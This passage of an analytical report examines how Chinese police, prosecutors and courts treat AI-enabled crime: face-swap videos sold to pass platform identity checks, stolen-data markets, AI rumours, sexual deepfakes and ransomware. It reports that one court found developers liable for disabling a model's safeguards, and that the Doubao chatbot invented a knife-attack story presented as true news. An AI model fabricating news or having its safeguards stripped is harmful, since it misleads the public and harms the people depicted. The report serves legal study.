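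The ministry has not continued to publish comparable figures. Its interim results for the 2026 campaign, in Xinhua's *Ministry of Public Security Publishes Ten Typical Cases of Online Crime* (2026), cover more than 36,000 cases of all kinds up to mid-September. They include over 4,100 cases of stolen personal data and 3,900 of hacking, but no separate count for face-swapping. The campaign figures therefore don't show whether face-swapping crime has grown since 2023.

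Prosecutors take over cases when the police have finished, and one of the larger AI frauds they have publicised involved no fake faces. *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures* (Gao, Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a gang that used AI voice robots to defraud 1,437 people of 35.86 million yuan. The victims lost about 25,000 yuan each on average, and the total was more than eight times what Guo sent. Automating routine phone calls may earn fraudsters more than impersonating someone convincingly.

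Everyone who wrote the paper works for the Beijing police, and the first author is a deputy director of the force. They concede that, in public safety, the police lag behind criminals in using AI.

### Forged faces in Qingdao

Fraudsters also use fake faces to pass automated identity checks. *Inside the Black Market behind "AI Face-Swapping" Fraud* (Wu, Shao and Wang, 2026), a Xinhua report from June 2026, describes a case from Jiaozhou, a smaller city that Qingdao administers in Shandong province. The suspects bought names, identity numbers and photographs for 5 to 10 yuan per person. With AI tools, they turned the photographs into short videos of faces that blinked and moved. They used the videos to pass the face checks on popular social media and video platforms, then sold the verified accounts.

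Police traced the money and the data across four provinces and arrested 14 people, most of them unemployed and in their early twenties. They seized 60 cloud servers and more than 50,000 face videos. The group had sold over 80,000 accounts and made more than 600,000 yuan. By June, prosecutors had the case and were deciding on charges.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*, a March 2026 entry in its database of AI incidents, is almost certainly about the same case. It describes a Qingdao network with the same method and the same total of more than 50,000 videos. No source explicitly confirms the match, but treating them as separate cases would probably count one case twice.

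The profit works out to about 7.5 yuan per account, although many of the accounts sold for 30 to 50 yuan. At those prices, the business depends on selling many accounts, and on face checks failing thousands of times. Xinhua called it fraud in its headline, but the investigators said the buyers used the accounts to advertise foreign gambling and pornography sites. The buyers wanted verified accounts because these have wider posting rights.

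The police have tried to improve identity checks as well as arrest the people who get past them. Gao and colleagues report that the police have worked with national laboratories to test the face recognition and "liveness" checks (which are supposed to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera) in messaging, gaming and financial apps. Companies had to upgrade their checks where the tests revealed weaknesses. The Jiaozhou gang still got past the checks on major platforms, so either the tests had missed something or the forgeries had improved since.

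### The trade in personal data

The gang relied on suppliers for stolen records. The suppliers got them from hackers who had broken into poorly protected institutions and from employees who sold the data they had access to. Resellers passed the records along on foreign sites. Three years earlier, Sun had described the same division of labour in Yang's *China warns crimes involving stolen personal data increasing* (2023), with separate people stealing the data, processing it, selling it and laundering the money.

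Personal data cases often involve insiders. In one of the ministry's 2026 cases, property workers in Chengdu sold home ownership records, which ended up with estate agents and decorating firms. In another, people at a logistics company and a contractor for a shopping platform helped a gang combine order and delivery data into detailed personal files. Prosecutors charged more than 4,400 people with personal data crimes in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Prosecutors target data crimes driven by black market* (Yang, 2025).

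Leaked face data is a special problem because people cannot change their faces. Liu Ximing, a security expert at the company Qi An Xin, told Xinhua that face checks normally collect and compare measurements, such as the distance between features. Some companies instead keep the whole photograph, including the background, which is far more useful to a forger.

In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the ministry issued rules on facial recognition, which took effect on 1 June. Companies must keep face data on the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or the law provides otherwise. They may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose. Any organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people or more must register with the cyberspace authorities.

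These limits should reduce future leaks, but they would have done little to stop the Jiaozhou gang, which used identity photographs that were already being sold.

### The network identity service

The ministry's more ambitious measure is the network identity service, which the deep synthesis provisions already list as a way to verify users. Article 33 of the anti-fraud law promotes its voluntary use and allows banks, telecoms operators and platforms to recheck suspicious accounts with it. The ministry, the CAC and four other departments issued detailed rules for the service in May 2025, which took effect on 15 July.

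It works roughly like this:

1. The user installs the state's app, lets the phone read the chip in their identity card, scans their face, and adds a phone number and a password.
2. The system checks these details and issues a "network number" (网号), a string of letters and digits that does not reveal the person's name, and a "network certificate" (网证).
3. When another app needs to know who the user is, the user approves the request with the state app.
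4. The other app receives confirmation that the person is genuine, normally without the name or identity number.

The state built the central platform, and the ministry and the CAC supervise it. It could reduce fraud in two ways. First, a shopping site that never holds its customers' identity numbers cannot leak them, so over time the black market should have less to sell. Second, a photograph is not enough to enrol if the phone has to read the identity card's chip, and the Jiaozhou gang bought people's photographs but presumably did not have their cards.

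But as long as the service is voluntary and platforms still accept an ordinary face scan, fraudsters can choose the face scan, which is the weaker check. The service also does not prevent a real person from enrolling honestly and then renting out the account.

Critics think the service creates a larger risk than the one it reduces. When the draft rules came out in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that the system would amount to monitoring everyone's online activity. The authorities reply that the service is voluntary and collects only the data it needs.

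China's real-name rules already allow the police to trace most accounts to a person, so the service does not end anonymity that people now have. But the police currently have to ask each platform who is behind an account. A central system could show in one place which services a person uses, so a single breach or dishonest official would expose far more. The objection seems right to that extent, and it would become much stronger if platforms began to require the service.

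### Scam compounds abroad

Many of the gangs that defraud people in China have worked from guarded compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia. Chinese police have helped dismantle large ones in northern Myanmar, in the Myanmar border town of Myawaddy and in Cambodia. Since 2025, other countries have handed over about 58,000 fraud suspects, according to Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026). The anti-fraud law lets immigration officers stop people from leaving for high-fraud regions if they strongly suspect them of links to fraud.

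All of this shows fraud on a very large scale, but very little of it concerns AI. Gao and colleagues write that Chinese and Myanmar police broke up gangs that used AI and brought the suspects back to China, but they give no numbers and do not say what the AI did. Compounds may well use chatbots and face-swapping, but the ministry's published results do not show how much.

### Why fraud is falling

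The ministry announced in June 2026 that reported telecom and online fraud cases had fallen year on year in each of the eight months from October 2025. Zhu Lei, a deputy director of the Criminal Investigation Bureau, attributed the decline to investigations, tighter regulation, technical countermeasures, publicity, warnings to victims and cooperation abroad. He did not credit AI tools separately.

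The September 2026 app cannot explain the decline because it came out after the period in question. The warning model and the detector could have helped if they were already running, but Jiang did not say when they started. The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, just before the decline began, but the nature of most fraud makes them a less likely cause than the timing suggests.

Ten kinds of scam make up 85% of cases, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *Telecom Fraud Cases in Mainland China Fall for Eight Months Running* (2026). The most common, at 25%, promises commissions for small online tasks. Fake investments account for about 40% of the losses. Impersonating a boss or an acquaintance, where a deepfake would be most useful, is only one of the ten. The ministry also listed four new features of current fraud, and AI was not among them. They were finding victims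 on online platforms, using obscure messaging apps, using apps that take over a phone, and taking payment in cash or gold.

The older measures are a more plausible explanation for the decline in fraud, though the only evidence is that the two coincided. Since 2025, the authorities have intercepted 3.6 billion scam calls, banned the installation of 64,000 fraudulent apps, and closed compounds that employed thousands of people. Police solved 258,000 cases in 2025, compared with 391,000 in the first eleven months of 2023, but the number of solved cases depends on police effort as well as the amount of crime. The ministry has not published how many frauds used AI before or after it introduced its AI tools, and without both figures the tools cannot be credited with part of the decline.

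## Punishing users for AI rumours, sexual deepfakes and malicious code, and the limits on police power

Police know roughly how to handle someone who uses a fake face to steal money, because that is fraud. They have more difficulty with users who post invented stories or fake nudes. These users may face a few days' detention or several years in prison, depending on how the police classify the post.

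The lighter option is an administrative penalty, which the police impose without a trial under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. A revised version of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, the first major overhaul in twenty years according to China Justice Observer's *China Revises Public Security Administration Punishments Law* (2025). Police who suspect a crime must pass the case on for prosecution rather than settle it with an administrative penalty. The table compares the maximum penalties under each route, with prison terms taken from the Criminal Law.

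| Conduct | Maximum police penalty | Main criminal offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading rumours | 10 days' detention and 1,000 yuan | Spreading false information about emergencies, epidemics, disasters or police incidents | 7 years |
| Insulting or defaming someone | 10 days and 1,000 yuan | Insult or defamation | 3 years |
| Making, selling or spreading obscene material | 15 days and 5,000 yuan | Doing so for profit | Life |
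| Making or spreading malicious programs | 15 days | Damaging computer systems | 15 years |

Neither law has a separate offence for AI, so the choice between the two routes depends mostly on how serious the conduct is. For a false report, the test is whether it seriously disrupted public order. For obscene material, the number of images and the money earned matter most. Insult and defamation differ because the victim normally has to bring the prosecution.

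The police can also punish a wider range of falsehoods than the courts. The criminal offence covers only invented emergencies, epidemics, disasters and police incidents, while article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law covers any rumour spread deliberately to disrupt public order. A made-up story about a carmaker's falling sales could therefore bring ten days' detention, but prosecutors would need a different charge to take it to court.

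### AI rumours

In the first half of 2026, police investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI tools to generate online rumours and dealt with more than 190 people, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026). That is just over one person per case, so most probably acted alone. Jiang Guoli, who announced the figures, did not say how many people received administrative penalties and how many faced prosecution.

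The ministry's Cyber Security Bureau and local police publish some cases, known as "typical cases", as warnings. Because the authorities choose them, they are better evidence of what the police want to deter than of what usually happens.

| User | AI content | Harm alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Guangxi | Interviews with people in police uniform, made to promote a business | Damage to the credibility of the police, disorder online | Administrative penalty |
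| Dong, Sichuan | A story about a knife attack | Public panic | Administrative penalty, order to delete posts |
| Xue, Henan | A video of a car crash | Damage to a company's reputation, worried customers | Administrative penalty |
| Liang and Guo, Shanghai | About 700,000 articles, including false stories about carmakers | Damage to companies' reputations and business | Criminal case |

Huang's case was among those the bureau released on 15 June. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) lists it beside several that involved no AI, including that of a user who falsely captioned unrelated videos as scenes from Myanmar scam compounds. The police gave Huang an administrative penalty but did not announce its type or length. If they used article 29, he could have received anything from a small fine to ten days' detention.

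Dong's case is the most troubling of the four. She asked Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a recent news story that was "true and based on verifiable evidence" and had a sensational headline. Doubao invented a drunken knife attack near a pedestrian street in her county, and she posted the story. Jiang Chenglong (2026) reports in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* that she had earned 15 yuan, about two dollars, from nearly a year of such posts.

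The police themselves said that Dong believed AI-generated content was true. Article 29 punishes people who spread rumours *deliberately*, and it is hard to see how someone can do that with a story she believes. She was careless, and an invented attack in a named place can frighten people who live there, but an order to delete the posts would have dealt with that.

The 14 cases the bureau released in mid-August concern rumours about companies, mainly carmakers. Xue posted his fake crash on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A man surnamed Yu made AI videos of another crash and of a company's boss to attract followers, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Both received administrative penalties. So did a man who told a livestream audience, apparently without using AI, that a car had hit a building and burned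 three street cleaners to death.

Only one person in the August cases faced criminal measures, and he was not accused of using AI. Legal Daily's *Cyber Security Bureau Publishes 14 Typical Cases of Online Rumours about Companies* (2026) identifies him as a Shanghai man surnamed Chi. Police say he falsely claimed that a company had hired people to smear its competitors and that its official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. They also accuse him of attacking other users. Xinhua, however, attributes the claim about the video to a man in Yangzhou. Criminal measures range from bail to custody and do not amount to a conviction.

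Chi's repeated attacks on other people may explain why the police treated these claims more severely than a fake video of a fatal crash, but the published summary is too short to tell. Judging by these cases, using AI does not by itself make the police treat a rumour more severely.

Scale does seem to matter. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Liang and Guo ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, using software that could rewrite over 100 articles in five minutes. The articles drew 80 million views and earned the pair just over 80,000 yuan. Each article averaged about 114 views and 0.11 yuan, so the business was viable only because AI had made writing almost free.

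The charge was illegal business operations, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026). This offence carries up to 15 years in prison. It also doesn't require the false story to be about an emergency, epidemic, disaster or police incident, and stories about car sales are none of these.

### Sexual deepfakes

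One of the first Chinese prosecutions over fake nudes involved a technician surnamed Bai at an internet company in Beijing. From June to August 2023 he advertised an "undressing" service online and charged 1.5 yuan per picture. Clients sent him photographs of students, teachers and female colleagues. He sold nearly 7,000 images to 351 people and earned almost 10,000 yuan, according to CCTV's *Inside the "AI Undressing" Black Market* (2026).

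Prosecutors in the city's Haidian district charged Bai with making and selling obscene material for profit. They also sought to hold him civilly liable for misusing people's personal information. He pleaded guilty at a hearing in April 2024. Global Times' *Man accused of using AI to create fake nude photos* (2024) covered the hearing before any verdict.

The same prosecutors have since brought a case against a man surnamed Zhang, who sold the tools instead of the pictures. Police caught him in June 2025. He had run groups on a foreign platform since August 2023. The first had 27,000 members, and several thousand people paid for his software and lessons. The price rose from about 60 yuan to 168 yuan, and he made more than 100,000 yuan. Zhang had not developed the underlying model, which was free for anyone to use.

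Bai's charge has a serious weakness for victims because it covers only obscene images. Investigators classed only about 1,500 of his images as obscene, less than a quarter of those he sold. Chinese law defines obscene material by its explicit sexual content, regardless of whether the person shown consented. A fake nude can therefore humiliate a woman in front of her colleagues without counting towards the offence.

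Courts have announced clearer sentences in cases that did not turn on images of real people:

| Case | Material | Income | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuyao, Zhejiang, 2026 | Over 370,000 images from a chatbot service | About 170,000 yuan | Six people, 3 years 1 month to 3 years 10 months |
| Wucheng, Zhejiang, October 2026 | Over 130,000 images of cartoon characters | Over 160,000 yuan | Seven people, 8 months to 2 years, all suspended |
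| AlienChat, Shanghai, December 2026 | Sexual text chats | Over 3.6 million yuan | Two people, 4 years and 18 months |

The Yuyao defendants argued that their users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that the developers had made the images in the legal sense, because they had deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and controlled what it could produce. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the case, told Legal Daily that courts should also allow for how easily AI inflates the number of images (*Developers Jailed for "Training" an AI Model to Produce Obscene Images*, 2026). That seems sensible, since thresholds designed for people who copied discs by hand would make running almost any such AI service a major crime.

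The Wucheng case, described in China Newsweek's *Confirmed as Obscene Material: Chen and Six Others Sentenced* (2026), shows how investigators calculate such a total. Each picture pack cost a few yuan, so police searched the suspects' WeChat and Alipay records for payments of 5, 10 or 15 yuan. The suspects then went through the list and picked out transfers from friends. The court suspended the sentences because all seven had clean records, admitted guilt and gave up their earnings.

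The appeal court in the AlienChat case changed the charge from making obscene material for profit to making and spreading it, but kept the prison terms (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026).

A user who makes no money can still be punished. Lawyers told China Youth Daily in *Will Sending Indecent Videos to Friends Be Illegal from Next Year?* (2025) that the police penalty for spreading obscene material applies to private messages, even those sent to one person. The penalty is heavier if the material involves a minor.

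### The rules on cyber violence

The law on insult and defamation suits cases of fake nudes better, because it protects a person's dignity and reputation. In September 2023, the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the ministry jointly issued the *Guiding Opinions on Punishing Cyber Violence*, which explain how to apply that law online. The opinions use "cyber violence" to mean abuse, false accusations and invasions of privacy that target individuals. At the press conference on the opinions, Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court stressed that cyber violence is not a separate offence. Officials therefore have to treat each case under an existing offence.

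The opinions call for heavier punishment in five situations, including using deep synthesis or other generative AI to publish illegal information and inventing sexual stories about someone. A person who posts a fake nude of a colleague could meet both conditions. The punishment must stay within existing limits, so the maximum sentence for defamation is still three years.

The opinions also state that the police should take over from the victim if the abuse seriously harms social order, for example by driving someone to suicide, or by targeting a random member of the public and spreading widely enough to cause a flood of malicious comments. In other cases the victim can sue, and a court can order the police to help identify an anonymous attacker. This help matters a great deal with deepfakes because the victim often doesn't know who made them.

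The draft Anti-Cyber-Violence Law, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 29 July 2026, would put much of this into statute. It would explicitly ban using generative AI for cyber violence. Platforms would have to look for such content, trace its source and report it. They could recheck suspicious accounts through the network identity service. The consultation ended on 28 August.

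The internet regulator would coordinate the work, and the police would investigate crimes and protect people in physical danger. For cases too minor to punish, article 40 would also give the police a new power to issue a written warning that identifies the abuser, describes the conduct and forbids them to continue.

Kenneth Zhou of the law firm JunHe points out in Conventus Law that platforms would share liability if they knew or should have known about the abuse and did nothing. He expects this to encourage platforms to give the authorities access to user data.

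The draft is supposed to help victims of deepfakes, but its definition covers "concentrated or sustained" attacks, which fits attacks by a group and may leave out one person who posts a single devastating picture. It also protects organisations, so a company facing a wave of angry customers could try to use it against them, although the draft requires an infringement of the company's legal rights.

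### Malicious code

The law treats malicious code the same whether a person wrote it or a chatbot generated it. Article 33 of the police penalties law covers anyone who deliberately makes or spreads a virus, if it causes harm. The article should therefore not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for a virus and never uses it.

In a well-known case from November 2023, police arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The suspects admitted they had used ChatGPT to improve their program. An attack like this would be a serious crime even without AI, and the charge depends far more on the extortion than on who wrote the code.

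### Who decides what is a rumour

The official case for punishing rumours is strongest where people could act on them. A false report of an attack or an explosion may cause panic and waste emergency services' time. In June, Shanxi's internet regulator argued that AI makes the problem worse because the content looks real and spreads quickly. In one of its cases, an employee made a video of an explosion at the company's factory that supposedly burned a worker's whole face.

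The main objection is that the penalties law does not define "rumour". Human Rights Watch similarly criticised vague wording in the draft Cybercrime Law. Under the penalties law, the same police force can find a post, decide that it is false and that it disrupted public order, and detain the person who wrote it.

Huang's case also involved a conflict of interest, because the police were punishing someone for harming the police. An officer with a personal stake in a case must withdraw from it, but this rule does not apply to the force as a whole. Huang was advertising a business with fake officers, which is a good reason to stop him. Damage to police credibility is a much weaker reason, because an accurate video of police misconduct would also cause it.

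The 2023 opinions protect critics to some extent. People who accuse others of wrongdoing online do not commit defamation unless they invent the facts or knowingly spread invented ones. Harsh or one-sided criticism is not an insult unless it is abusive. But these protections apply only to insult and defamation, and the police can still treat the same post as a rumour under article 29.

The procedure offers some safeguards. Police must tell the person what they plan to do and why, listen to the defence, and have evidence other than a confession. Anyone they punish can ask for an administrative review or go to court, but an appeal does not automatically postpone detention. The person has to ask the police for a delay, and anyone who doesn't get one will usually be released long before a judge hears the case.

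The right to a hearing is also oddly limited. The police must offer one before they impose a fine of 4,000 yuan or more, but not before they detain an adult for ten days, which for most people is a much heavier punishment. They may hold a hearing in a complex or high-profile case if they think it necessary.

The revised law also seals the records of these penalties. This helps people like Dong, who might otherwise struggle to find a job because of a post that earned her almost nothing. But researchers and journalists cannot check how the police use article 29 and have to rely on the cases the police choose to publish.

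### The police's own use of AI

The police also use AI and large-scale data analysis to watch for offences. The best-documented example is the fraud warning model that Jiang Guoli described in July. It presumably has to process data about a large number of innocent calls to find the suspicious ones.

The AI rules that the ministry helped to issue do not seem to cover this model. Article 2 of the deep synthesis provisions limits them to internet information services that use the technology, and a tool for officers to analyse calls is not such a service. The 2023 measures on generative AI exclude systems that are not offered to the public. Anyone can use the new anti-fraud app, however, so if it generates its advice with a language model, the 2023 measures should apply, and the police would be among the authorities responsible for supervising their own product.

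Article 138 of the penalties law bars the police from selling the personal information they collect in public order cases, giving it to outsiders or using it for purposes unrelated to public order or crime. Officers who break this rule face discipline or prosecution. But the permitted purposes are very broad, and the article would not obviously stop the police from running a photograph taken in a rumour case through a face-recognition search in an unrelated investigation.

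The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies too, and lets them process personal data only within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. This could limit a system that monitors calls, but the police make the first judgement about what their duties require, and people whose calls the model has checked are unlikely to know that they have anything to challenge.
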